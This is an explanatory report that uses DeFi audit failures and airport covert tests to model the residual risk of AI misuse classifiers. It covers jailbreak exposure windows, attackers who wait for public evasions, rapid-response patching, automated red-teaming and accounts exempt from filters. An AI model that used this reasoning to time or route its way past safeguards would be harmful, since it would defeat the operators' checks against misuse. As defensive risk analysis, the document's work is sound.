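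In a smart contract audit, hired specialists read the code, run automated tools on it and give the developers a list of flaws graded by severity. They usually work for a fixed fee over a few weeks before launch. Some projects also hold contests, in which many independent auditors compete to find flaws, or offer bug bounties, which reward anyone who reports a flaw after launch. Most of these projects belong to decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers services such as lending and trading without a bank.

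Attackers can practise on a private copy of a smart contract's code, and one flaw can be enough to drain all of a project's funds. DeFi hack rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI classifier will fail, but the reasons reviews didn't prevent the hacks are more widely useful.

| Project | Attack | Loss before recoveries | Why reviews didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomad | August 2022 | $190 million | The code changed after the audit began |
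| Team Finance | October 2022 | $14.5 million | Auditors flagged the faulty function, but the flaw remained |
| Euler | March 2023 | about $200 million | Auditors missed the flaw |
| Raft | November 2023 | $6.7 million | Auditors missed the flaw |
| KyberSwap | November 2023 | about $48 million | Auditors missed the flaw |
| Balancer | November 2025 | $121 million | Several reasons together |
| Drift | April 2026 | $285 million | Attackers deceived people who approve transactions |
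| KelpDAO | April 2026 | $292 million | The project relied on a single signer |

### Flaws in reviewed code

*Smart Contract Audits Have Failed* (Fang, 2023) reports that Euler, a lending service, had ten audits from six firms before the attack. If each audit had an independent 30% chance of missing a given flaw, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But Omniscia, one of the six firms, said none of its audits covered the faulty feature. CryptoPotato reports that an outside audit did cover it but missed the flaw, which stayed in the live code for eight months. According to Rekt's *Euler Finance*, Sherlock, another of Euler's auditors, took responsibility for missing it. If only one audit covered the feature, the chance of a miss in this example is 30%, no matter how many audits covered the rest of the project.

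Euler had also offered a bug bounty of up to $1 million, so anyone who found the flaw could report it for that reward or steal about 200 times as much, at the risk of prosecution. Euler eventually recovered the stolen money, according to BlockSec's *DeFi Exploit Analysis* (2023).

Raft, which issued a digital currency, is a clearer case of auditors missing a flaw. Its developers said that neither Trail of Bits nor Hats Finance had detected the vulnerabilities in their audits of the contracts. Cointelegraph's *DeFi vulnerability leading to $6.7M exploit ‘not detected’ by auditors* puts the loss at $6.7 million. Michael Lewellen of the security firm OpenZeppelin told Blockworks, for *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee*, that a mismatch between the audited code and the code in use was not the problem, and pointed out that Trail of Bits had recommended better testing.

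KyberSwap, a trading service, lost far more later that month. Its developers listed several earlier reviews, including one by the firm ChainSecurity and a contest run by Sherlock. The list doesn't show how many of the reviewers examined the faulty lines of code.

More recently, developers at Aftermath Finance introduced a flaw in August 2025, and the firm OtterSec reviewed the code that November without flagging it. An attacker exploited the flaw in April 2026, according to Crypto News Live's *Aftermath Finance Postmortem* (2026), which summarizes the project's post-mortem.

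Exploitable bugs can survive even formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code meets a specification. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang et al.) describes an accounting error that cost the lending service Compound more than $80 million after nine rounds of auditing and formal verification had missed it. Formal verification covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

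### Balancer's old flaw

Balancer, another trading service, had a flaw in the way it rounded numbers. Trail of Bits, one of its auditors, published a history of its own reviews after the attack, in Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025):

- **April 2021:** The flaw was not yet in the code. Trail of Bits found similar rounding problems and wrote guidance on how to avoid them.
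- **October 2021:** While reviewing one kind of pool (a shared fund that users trade against), Trail of Bits noticed the flaw in how the pool used a shared library of calculations. It couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit the flaw there, so it recorded the severity as "undetermined".
- **September 2022:** Trail of Bits reviewed the kind of pool that attackers later drained, but the agreed scope excluded the shared library.

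Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write that their firm, OpenZeppelin, had also audited Balancer, but only versions that predated the flaw. The attack therefore followed a change in the code, a warning of unknown importance and a gap in the scope of a later audit. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that the emergency response protected or recovered 38% of the money.

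Trail of Bits has a reputation to protect, but its explanation for the warning's low priority is plausible. In 2021 the industry didn't consider rounding errors a major threat. Attackers then used one to drain Hundred Finance in 2023 and exploited the same vulnerability at Sonne Finance in 2024. A flaw can therefore become more dangerous without any change to the code, because attackers learn how to exploit it. Developers should reassess old findings of unknown severity whenever someone exploits a similar flaw elsewhere. Operators of AI services can do the same with evasions that once produced only useless answers.

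Balancer was also unusual in being hacked long after launch. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, studied 4,108 DeFi projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and found that nearly 80% of hacks came within six months of launch. Long survival is therefore some evidence that a project has no easy flaws. But older projects may be hacked less partly because some have lost their users, and an empty contract isn't worth attacking. Old contracts that still hold a lot of money remain attractive targets, especially as automated search gets cheaper.

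### Code that changed after the audit

Nomad was a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The firm Quantstamp audited it in June 2022, two months before the attack. In *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, Tong, who works for the auditing firm Zellic, reports that Quantstamp says the developers introduced the faulty code after the audit had begun. Tong compared the audited code with the code in use and found that auditors had reviewed only 18.6% of the code in the file that contained the flaw.

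Let c be the share of flaws that lie in reviewed code, and m the share of those flaws that the reviewers miss. Then:

share of all flaws missed = 1 − c × (1 − m)

If flaws were spread evenly through Nomad's file, 18.6% of them would be in the code the auditors reviewed (c = 18.6%). Auditors who missed 10% of the flaws in that code would then miss 83% of the flaws in the whole file. Perfect auditors would still miss 81%. The true figures could be worse, because new code has had less testing and may contain more flaws.

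An unreviewed change also helps attackers decide where to look. Tong writes that attackers like to start with code that nobody else has examined, and anyone can find it by comparing public versions. Dave Schwed of the security firm Halborn told Blockworks that audit reports should identify the exact version reviewed, so that software can compare it with the version in use. A red-team report on an AI service likewise needs to identify the exact model, filters and filter thresholds tested.

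### Warnings that did not lead to a fix

In early 2022, the firm Hacken audited Team Finance, a service that holds tokens for other projects. Months later, the developers added a function for moving funds to a new system. Zokyo, another auditing firm, reviewed the new function in August and reported two critical problems. The developers replied that they had intended to let users do one of the things Zokyo warned about. In October, an attacker stole $14.5 million through the function. The project later got the money back.

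It is doubtful that Zokyo had found the flaw. According to Hacken's *Why Team Finance was exploited for $14.5 million, despite its audit*, Zokyo came close, but the fix its report implied would have left the vulnerability in place, so the developers could have followed Zokyo's advice and still lost the money. Hacken is not neutral, since it competes with Zokyo and had audited an earlier version itself.

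In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues checked whether the audit reports of 43 projects attacked between April 2018 and April 2022 mentioned the flaw that the attackers exploited.

| What the audit report contained | Projects |
|---|---|
| A mention of the exploited flaw | 7 |
| A search for that kind of flaw, which failed to detect it | 11 |
| No mention of the flaw | 25 |

Of the seven projects whose auditors had mentioned the flaw, three had left it unfixed, one had partly fixed it and one gave no clear answer. The other two had fixed it, which suggests that the fix was inadequate or never reached the code in use. The 25 reports that don't mention the flaw are harder to interpret, because some auditors may have looked for it without recording it, while others may never have considered it.

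A review removes a flaw only if several steps succeed. As with the stages of an attack, their chances can be multiplied if each is conditional on the steps before it:

chance of removal = P(in scope) × P(found) × P(correctly explained) × P(fixed in the code in use)

For example, if the four steps needed to remove a flaw have success chances of 80%, 80%, 90% and 80%, the flaw has a 46% chance of being removed. A test that measured only whether auditors found flaws in the code they reviewed would give a miss rate of 20%, but 54% of the flaws would remain.

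### Failures outside the code

The two largest losses in the table did not come from faulty contract code. KelpDAO's contracts worked as written, according to OpenZeppelin, and the failure was in a configuration choice that no audit had covered. Runtime Verification describes this configuration as one signer protecting $292 million, with no backup. LayerZero, whose technology the project used, said that KelpDAO had ignored repeated recommendations to require several independent verifiers. Rekt's *Wrong Attack Surface* reports that KelpDAO disputes this.

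At Drift, attackers spent several weeks deceiving the people who approved transactions. Auditors had found nothing wrong with the code, but nobody had asked them to examine who could approve transactions.

It would be unfair to count these weaknesses as misses, since the auditors weren't asked to look for them, but they still belong in an estimate of residual risk because customers lose their money either way. Hacken attributes 88% of the $764 million in losses it recorded for the second quarter of 2026 to operational failures. If the 88% is a share of the money lost, perfect code reviews could have prevented at most 12% of that quarter's losses. But Drift and KelpDAO made up about three-quarters of the total, so the percentage could be very different in a quarter without two such large thefts.

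AI safeguards can fail in a similar way. In Anthropic's test of its prototype classifiers, the service could keep sending an answer after the classifier had correctly flagged it. The classifier's miss rate doesn't count these failures.

### What auditors find and what attackers use

Zhang and colleagues collected 516 exploitable flaws from 2021 and 2022, 462 from 113 auditing contests on the platform Code4rena and 54 from reports of attacks and bug bounties. After excluding cases such as theft by insiders, they had 341 flaws from the contests and 44 from the reports. They then checked whether any of 37 automated methods covered each type of flaw.

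In both groups, these methods could not detect 79.5% of the flaws. This estimate is generous to the tools, because the researchers assumed that each one would catch every flaw of the types it covered. They also ran two of the tools on the data, and neither found any of the flaws classified as undetectable.

But 79.5% may overstate the tools' miss rate, because developers may have used such tools before the contests and fixed what they found, which would have kept those flaws out of the data. Suppose tools had removed 600 flaws before people found the 385 in the study. The tools would then cover about 69% of all 985 flaws, even though they covered only 20.5% of those that remained. Judging a filter only on the attacks that got past it would overstate its miss rate in the same way. The tools also date from 2022 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to what automated search can find now.

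Among the flaws beyond the tools, those that attackers and bounty hunters used were quite different from those that auditors found in contests:

| Type of flaw | Share of 271 contest flaws | Share of 35 flaws from attacks and bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a price that attackers can manipulate | 5.9% | 34.3% |
| Access checks that are too weak on some routes | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Accounting errors | 26.6% | 8.6% |
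| Failure to give each user or asset a unique identity | 15.9% | 2.9% |

The price flaws were also the hardest to find. In contests, 75% of them had only one finder, compared with 43% of the identity flaws. Auditors probably remove many of the easier flaws before launch, which leaves attackers with a harder mix. Attackers may also prefer flaws that pay well. Only 12 of the 35 flaws were price flaws, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large enough that an auditor's average success in contests is a poor measure of protection against theft.

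The number of finders also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the contests missed. The statistician Anne Chao published a formula in 1984 for estimating how many species a survey has failed to see:

minimum unseen = (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

Of the contest flaws that the tools could not detect, 54% had only one finder and 20% had exactly two. For every 100 such flaws found, the formula estimates that at least 54² / (2 × 20), or about 73, more went unreported. The contests would then have found at most about 58% of the flaws that the auditors were able to find.

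The formula assumes that auditors search independently. But Code4rena pays less for a flaw that several people report, which encourages auditors to look where others won't. This increases the number of flaws that only one auditor finds and could make the estimate too high. The contests also lasted only three to seven days, so a longer search might have found many of the flaws that auditors missed.

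### Why 92% and 25% are not miss rates

Two figures that seem to measure how well audits work differ widely. Fang writes that 92% of the smart contracts hacked in 2022 had been audited. Tong writes that 15 of the 20 largest hacks on a public leaderboard hit unaudited code, so 25% hit audited code. Fang's company sells a monitoring service and presents audits as inadequate, while Tong's company sells audits.

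Both figures could be correct, because they cover different hacks and probably define an audit differently. Fang studied incidents from one year, while the leaderboard ranks hacks by size. Tong counts Nomad as unaudited because the auditors never reviewed the faulty code, but a count of all projects that had been through an audit would include it. Fang's data are available only on request, and one of his sentences could mean that 92% is a share of the money lost.

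Neither figure can show whether audited projects get hacked less often, because both leave out the projects that nobody hacked. Suppose 900 of 1,000 projects have had an audit, and attackers hack ten audited projects and ten others. The audited projects were hacked at one-ninth the rate of the rest (1.1% compared with 10%), but audits would look useless to someone who saw only the hacked projects, because half of those had an audit.

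In general, let A be the share of all projects that have had an audit, and h the share of hacked projects that have had one. Then:

hack rate with an audit / hack rate without = [h / (1 − h)] / [A / (1 − A)]

The table applies this formula to Fang's and Tong's figures and to the study by Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, who found 43 exploited flaws in audited projects and 140 in unaudited ones. A result below 1 means audited projects were hacked at a lower rate than unaudited ones.

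| Source | Share of hacks on audited projects | Result if 25% of all projects have an audit | Result if 46% do | Result if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | 92% | 34 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Tong | 25% | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Feng, Hitsch and colleagues | 23% | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The 46% comes from Landsman and colleagues' sample, which includes many small projects. The share could be much higher among the large projects that end up on a leaderboard. An analyst can't choose a column without the right share for each list of hacks.

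Even the correct result would compare hack rates, not measure the share of flaws that auditors miss. Suppose auditors find 4,900 of 5,000 serious flaws, and attackers later exploit ten of the remaining 100. Every hacked project in this example had an audit, but the auditors' miss rate is only 2%. The miss rate can't be calculated from a list of hacks because the list leaves out the 4,900 flaws that the auditors found.

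### Comparing similar projects

Projects that hold more money are more attractive to attackers and also have more reason to pay for an audit. This can make audits appear to increase risk even when they reduce it. In the following fictional example, an audit halves the hack rate for both large and small projects:

| Projects | Number | Hacked | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, audited | 180 | 18 | 10% |
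| Large, unaudited | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Small, audited | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Small, unaudited | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| All audited | 480 | 21 | 4.4% |
| All unaudited | 520 | 14 | 2.7% |

Overall, attackers hack the audited projects 1.6 times as often, because most large projects have an audit and most small ones don't.

Landsman and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. About 4% of the projects were hacked within six months of launch, and the rate was higher among audited projects. Audited projects also tended to hold more money on their first day and to rely more often on outside data such as prices, which adds risks. Hack rates did not clearly differ between audited projects and similar unaudited ones.

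After matching, the estimated odds of a hack were about 16% higher for audited projects, but only about 200 projects in the whole sample were hacked. Even if the comparison had included all of them, split evenly between audited and unaudited projects, the 95% range would run from about 13% lower odds to 54% higher. Audits might therefore reduce hacks slightly. A larger benefit is still possible if audited projects were riskier in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

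Their other test used an August 2022 FBI warning that advised investors to check whether a DeFi project had been audited. After the warning, audits became about 11 percentage points more common among projects governed by their token holders, relative to other projects. The researchers again found no clear effect on hacks, but a shift of that size provides only a weak test.

An auditor's quality may matter more than whether a project has an audit. Landsman and colleagues call an auditor top-tier if it is one of the three largest by market share, which is an imperfect measure of skill. With one method, they found no clear benefit from using these firms, but with two others, they found that projects using them had fewer hacks and smaller losses.

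The size of that benefit is hard to believe, though. If we read the equation for one of these methods as written, hiring a top-tier auditor reduces the chance of a hack by 171 percentage points, which is impossible. The corresponding estimate for bug bounties is a 28-point reduction, even though only about 4% of projects were hacked within six months of launch. The direction of these effects may still be right, but an analyst shouldn't use their size in a risk estimate.

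Bounties could plausibly help, because people keep searching after launch and can examine new code. But a project has to survive long enough to start a bounty programme, and most hacks happen early. This could make bounties look more effective than they are.

### Covert tests at airports

Undercover testers simulate attacks on airport security by trying to take forbidden items past the screeners. In June 2015, ABC News reported that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The measured miss rate was 96%, with a 95% lower bound of 89% if the tests were independent.

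The testers were trying to get through, so the figure applies more to a prepared attacker than to a forgetful passenger. An attacker who knew less about the screening might do worse, and the prospect of a search may deter some people.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, set up a process in 2015 to address weaknesses of this kind. The GAO later reported that the TSA had improved its covert testing, but that the new process "has not yet resolved any identified security vulnerabilities" (quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*). Better testing was therefore not enough to get problems fixed, though individual airports may have fixed some weaknesses outside the process.

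The earlier formula for an attacker's expected finds assumed that the defender fixes every flaw the review uncovers. If the defender fixes only a share φ of them, the formula becomes:

expected usable finds = F × (1 − e^(−a/T)) × [1 − φ × (1 − e^(−d/T))]

In the example with ten flaws that each take 10,000 hours to find, a 30,000-hour review reduced the number of flaws the attacker could expect to find from 0.95 to 0.05. If the defender fixes only half of what the review uncovers, that number is 0.5. If the defender fixes nothing, it stays at 0.95, however good the testers are. The most direct way to check each repair is to repeat the original test.

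## Writing down the residual risk and keeping it current

An estimate of residual risk has to account for evasions that attackers find themselves and evasions that others have published, as well as the number of attackers and the harm a successful attack does. It also needs a date, because operators block old evasions and people find new ones.

### The full calculation

Let A be the number of serious attackers in a year, s the chance that one of them finds an evasion alone, and w the chance that a public evasion is open when they try. Let c be the added chance that a success leads to harm, compared with what the same attacker could do without the model, and D the size of that harm. If the two routes are independent:

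expected harm per year = A × [1 − (1 − s) × (1 − w)] × c × D

Suppose an AI service faces 50 serious attackers a year. If each made one try at a miss rate of 0.1% and no evasion was public, there would be 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. If searching raised each attacker's chance of success to 5%, there would be 2.5 successes a year. If four evasions a year also became public and each stayed open for five days, a public evasion would be open for 5.5% of the year. The total would then rise to 5.1 successes a year, about 100 times the first figure.

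If each success adds a 1% chance of an attack that does $200 million of damage, the expected harm is about $10 million a year. The chance of at least one such attack in a given year is about 5%, so most years would have no damage.

So far, each attacker tries on a random day. Attackers who can wait for a public evasion do much better. If n evasions a year appear at random and each stays open for d days, the chance that at least one is open at some point during a wait of W days is:

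1 − e^(−n × (W + d) / 365)

With four evasions a year and five-day windows, that chance is 32% for an attacker willing to wait 30 days, 65% for 90 days and 98% for a year. If all 50 attackers were willing to wait a year, about 49 would succeed, and the expected harm would rise to $98 million.

This assumes that a few days of access are enough. An attacker who needs 20 days of help from the model would have to use every public evasion for a year. If the operator halved the window, the same attacker would need two years.

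### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers a year | 50 | 10 to 200 | $2 million to $41 million |
| Chance of success by own search | 5% | 1% to 20% | $6 million to $24 million |
| Public evasions a year | 4 | 1 to 12 | $6 million to $21 million |
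| Days each stays open | 5 | 1 to 30 | $6 million to $36 million |
| Days attackers will wait | 0 | 0 to 365 | $10 million to $98 million |
| Added chance that a success leads to harm | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | $1 million to $51 million |
| Size of the harm | $200 million | $50 million to $2 billion | $3 million to $102 million |

Two inputs unrelated to the classifier's miss rate, the size of the harm and the attackers' patience, can each raise the estimate about tenfold here. With other ranges, a different input could have the largest effect.

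The number of attackers, the chance of harm and its size multiply everything else, so doubling any of them doubles the estimate. The two routes to an evasion roughly add up, so closing one leaves the other open. Which route to work on depends on how quickly the operator already closes public evasions:

| Days each public evasion stays open | Successes a year | If success by own search halves | If the window halves |
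|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 18 | 17 | 10 |

Halving the miss rate usually achieves less than the third column suggests, because it doesn't halve the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. In the earlier example with goals of unequal difficulty, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at one goal had a 30% chance of success at an average miss rate of 0.1%, and would still have a 22% chance at 0.05%. For an attacker who can see all six stages of a one-in-a-million search, halving the miss rate raises the number of attempts needed only from 60 to 67.

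Halving the miss rate reduces risk more than halving the time public evasions stay open if attackers don't share their evasions, or if the operator already closes public ones within a day. It also works well if bans and identity checks limit each attacker to a few attempts, because the chance of success is then nearly proportional to the miss rate. A better classifier may also reduce the number of evasions that become public. Against attackers who will wait 30 days, halving that number cuts the chance of finding a working public evasion from 32% to 17%, while halving the time each stays open cuts it only to 30%.

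### Inside the exposure window

The exposure window has four parts:

window = time to detect + time to triage + time to patch + time to retest and release

Suppose the fictional service takes two days to notice an evasion, half a day to decide how serious it is, one day to build a patch, and a day and a half to test and release it. Halving the time to notice evasions would save a day, twice as much as halving the time to build patches.

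Operators can easily underestimate the window because their records tend to start when someone reports an evasion, not when attackers first have it. An average over closed cases also leaves out unreported evasions. If an operator closes three evasions in five days each and never notices a fourth that works all year, the average window in its records is five days.

**Detection.** In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes paying outside firms to search the dark web for public jailbreaks and markets that sell them. For chemical and biological weapons, it had put less emphasis on analysing conversations after the fact because the results weren't actionable enough. Detection therefore depends more on people publishing, selling or reporting the jailbreaks they find, and is more likely to miss an attacker who keeps one secret. Anthropic still lists offline monitoring of conversations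 among the safeguards that accompany Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

Anthropic's response time depends on how widely known a jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, how many requests it works on, what a fix would require, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. This is sensible if staff are scarce. But an analyst can't apply the average response time to every jailbreak, because Anthropic may respond most slowly to obscure ones.

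The most useful early experiment on patching is *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well a filter can learn from a single example of a new attack. It tried six kinds of jailbreak on three language models and compared five ways of responding. In the best of these, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each observed jailbreak, and the researchers retrained the filter on them.

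After the filter had learned from one example of each kind of attack, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. The success rate of modified versions that the filter had not seen fell by a factor of more than 15. Without the generated variations, the average success rate across both groups was about 12%, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

These results show that a patch can cover much more than the exact prompt someone reported. Because the researchers had prepared the modified versions in advance, the results don't show that a patch would stop an attacker who adapts to it. The models are also old now. The study assumed that the operator could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, so it tested only the patching part of the window.

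A patch that cuts a jailbreak's success rate 15-fold may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If a modified jailbreak worked half the time before the patch, it would work about 3.3% of the time afterwards, and an attacker making 30 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. After a 240-fold reduction, the chance would be 6%. Testers should therefore make many attempts with new variations before the operator records the evasion as closed.

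### What a hurried patch costs

An operator can shorten the window by releasing a crude patch first and a precise one later, but the crude patch should have an expiry date. Suppose the fictional service, with its million harmless requests a month, blocks an extra 1% of them while engineers work on a better filter. If that takes three days, the crude patch causes about 1,000 wrongful blocks. If nobody removes it, it causes 10,000 a month, twice as many as the original classifier.

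In October 2024, Anthropic published plans that included another stopgap: changing the model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits if a patch wasn't ready. A permanent fix can also inconvenience users. For example, the classifier that ended the Fable 5 suspension flagged routine coding more often.

Peng and colleagues kept the retrained filter from blocking many more harmless requests by adjusting its threshold to match the original refusal rate. But they tested it on harmless requests from the same collection as those in the training data. They acknowledge that the filter may have partly adapted to that collection, so it could block more harmless requests on a real service.

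### Bug bounties and automated search

A bounty can shorten the time it takes to detect an evasion by giving people a reason to report it instead of publishing or selling it. Anthropic offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and smaller payments for narrower ones. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part, all working on the same eight questions about biology.

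Later results suggest that automated search can do this work much faster. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

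The comparison was demanding because the system had to match the best participant each time. However, Anthropic set and judged the test itself, and the summary doesn't give the computing cost. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original goal as outperforming the hundreds of bounty participants collectively, which the company had only moderate confidence it would achieve.

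An operator with such a system could search for new evasions after every patch. But if attackers can build something similar, months of human testing that found nothing are weaker evidence than they used to be. The analyst should then raise the estimated chance that attackers succeed through their own search, or state that the estimate applies only to attackers without such tools.

### What a safety case counts as enough

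Clymer and colleagues count safeguards as sufficient if the model adds less than a set amount of expected harm, and if the developer can restore that condition before the risk crosses the limit. Their calculation treats safeguards as a delay. The yearly risk is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how the time that attackers will spend varies. (The paper's formula for the risk with no AI model uses the success curve for a model without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

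Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then:

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

For example, suppose 20 attackers will each spend 60 days and another 20 will each spend 120. Without safeguards, each attacker has a 10% chance of success after 60 days and 20% after 120, so six succeed on average. If finding an evasion takes 60 days, the first group runs out of time and the second has only 60 days left. The average falls to two successes, ignoring anything the attackers could achieve without the model.

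A red team estimates E(r). Clymer and colleagues want its members to be more skilled than the expected attackers, receive large rewards for success, and hold no shares in the company. A separate test measures how much time account bans add.

The safety case also covers a sudden failure. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless, and three months pass before the risk exceeds the limit. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which would keep the risk within the limit. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to misuse the model or when they start. If attackers have been waiting for a jailbreak, the risk could exceed the limit much sooner. Clymer and colleagues also say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

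The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives five steps for building such an argument. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, assesses it, and argues that it shows the safeguards meet the requirement. How strict the result is therefore depends on the requirement the developer chose at the start.

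A developer may not need this argument for a weak model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's inability to do the harm from those that rely on safeguards. Estimates of evasion matter only for the second kind.

### The developers' own criteria

Anthropic's standard is mainly a set of protections and a goal, and sets no maximum miss rate. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under version 3.0, which introduced the present structure in February, Anthropic committed to keeping at least its "ASL-3" protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these protections include classifiers, access controls and security measures, and the commitment holds whatever competitors do.

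Anthropic's stated goal is to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, with safeguards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. It also says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave its overall judgement that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". This judgement relies on the premise that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would make a brief or unreliable jailbreak much less useful. Anthropic acknowledges that it would be less confident if a single session could produce a usable plan.

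The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a model with high capability in a dangerous area. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation to the company's leaders. Like Anthropic's standard, the framework leaves a lot to judgement. An outside reviewer would need to know the assumptions behind a decision to tell whether another expert would make the same decision.

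### What a reviewer should demand

These items let a reviewer repeat the calculation or see where it fails. The entries are fictional.

| Item | Example of a usable entry | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt budget | 1,000 attempts per goal, over up to 20 accounts | Using a one-try miss rate for a persistent attacker |
| Feedback allowed | Testers saw refusals but no classifier scores | Applying results from blind search to guided search |
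| Interval | No misses in 3,000 independent tests, so at most 0.1% with 95% confidence | Treating no misses as a miss rate of zero |
| Joint misses | Ten of 10,000 attacks passed both filters | Multiplying the filters' separate miss rates |
| Scope | Biology requests through the public app, excluding exempt customers | Extending the result to topics or users nobody tested |
| Date and versions | Model, filters and thresholds in use on 1 October | Relying on tests of a system that has since changed |
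| Events that void the estimate | A new model, or a public universal jailbreak | Quoting the figure after its assumptions have failed |

Scope is especially important because some traffic may never reach the classifiers. Anthropic exempts certain vetted users from its classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. An attacker who stole one of those accounts wouldn't need to evade the classifiers.

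Traffic can also bypass a filter in ways the estimate doesn't account for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Contractors are not a random sample of attackers, so the number of chats is a poor measure of the harm. But if 1% of the harmful requests an operator receives skip a filter that misses 0.1%, the overall miss rate is about 1.1%. An operator that discovers such a gap should treat its estimate as invalid until someone has recalculated it.

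The August report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of these reports, had not requested one. A month's delay matters more for a system whose model and filters change every few weeks than for a stable one, because those changes can make the report obsolete.

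Operators can set numerical thresholds for some warning signs in advance. The fictional estimate assumes four public evasions a year, or one every three months on average. If that were right, the chance of four or more in three months would be about 2%. An operator could therefore decide to make a new estimate if four occur in a quarter, or if any evasion stays open for more than 20 days.

### When the inputs are guesses

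A fair objection is that nobody knows how many serious attackers there are or how often a useful answer leads to an attack. Even careful experiments measure these things only indirectly. In a trial described in Anthropic's February report, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. But every participant made critical errors, so the 38-point difference can't be used as the added chance of a successful attack.

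Any decision to release a model depends on guesses about these inputs, whether or not anyone writes them down. Writing them down at least lets others dispute a particular number. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it more helpful than having no model.

Giving the inputs as ranges shows how much their uncertainty affects the estimate. In the example, the number of attackers, the added chance of harm and the size of the harm have the least evidence. The expected harm is about $50,000 a year if all three are at the low end of their ranges and about $2 billion if all three are at the high end. Such a wide range is little help, but all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless the same mistake affects them all.

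Suppose instead that the inputs vary independently, that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The combined 90% range is then about $0.5 million to $220 million, with a median of $10 million. A small chance of very large harm raises the average to about $60 million. Residual risk is an expected harm, so reporting only the median would understate it about sixfold.

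It can be easier to ask how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision, because experts who can't agree on an exact number may still agree on whether it is above or below a threshold. If the operator will accept an expected harm of up to $25 million a year, the central estimate stays within that limit until there are more than about 120 attackers, or until the added chance of harm exceeds about 2.5%.

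A worst case should assume that the safeguards fail completely, which avoids guessing how well they work. With the other inputs at their central values, all 50 attackers succeed and the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the operator can restrict access within a month and attackers arrive evenly through the year, the failure costs about $8 million. If all 50 are waiting for the failure and need only a few days of access, it still costs the full $100 million.
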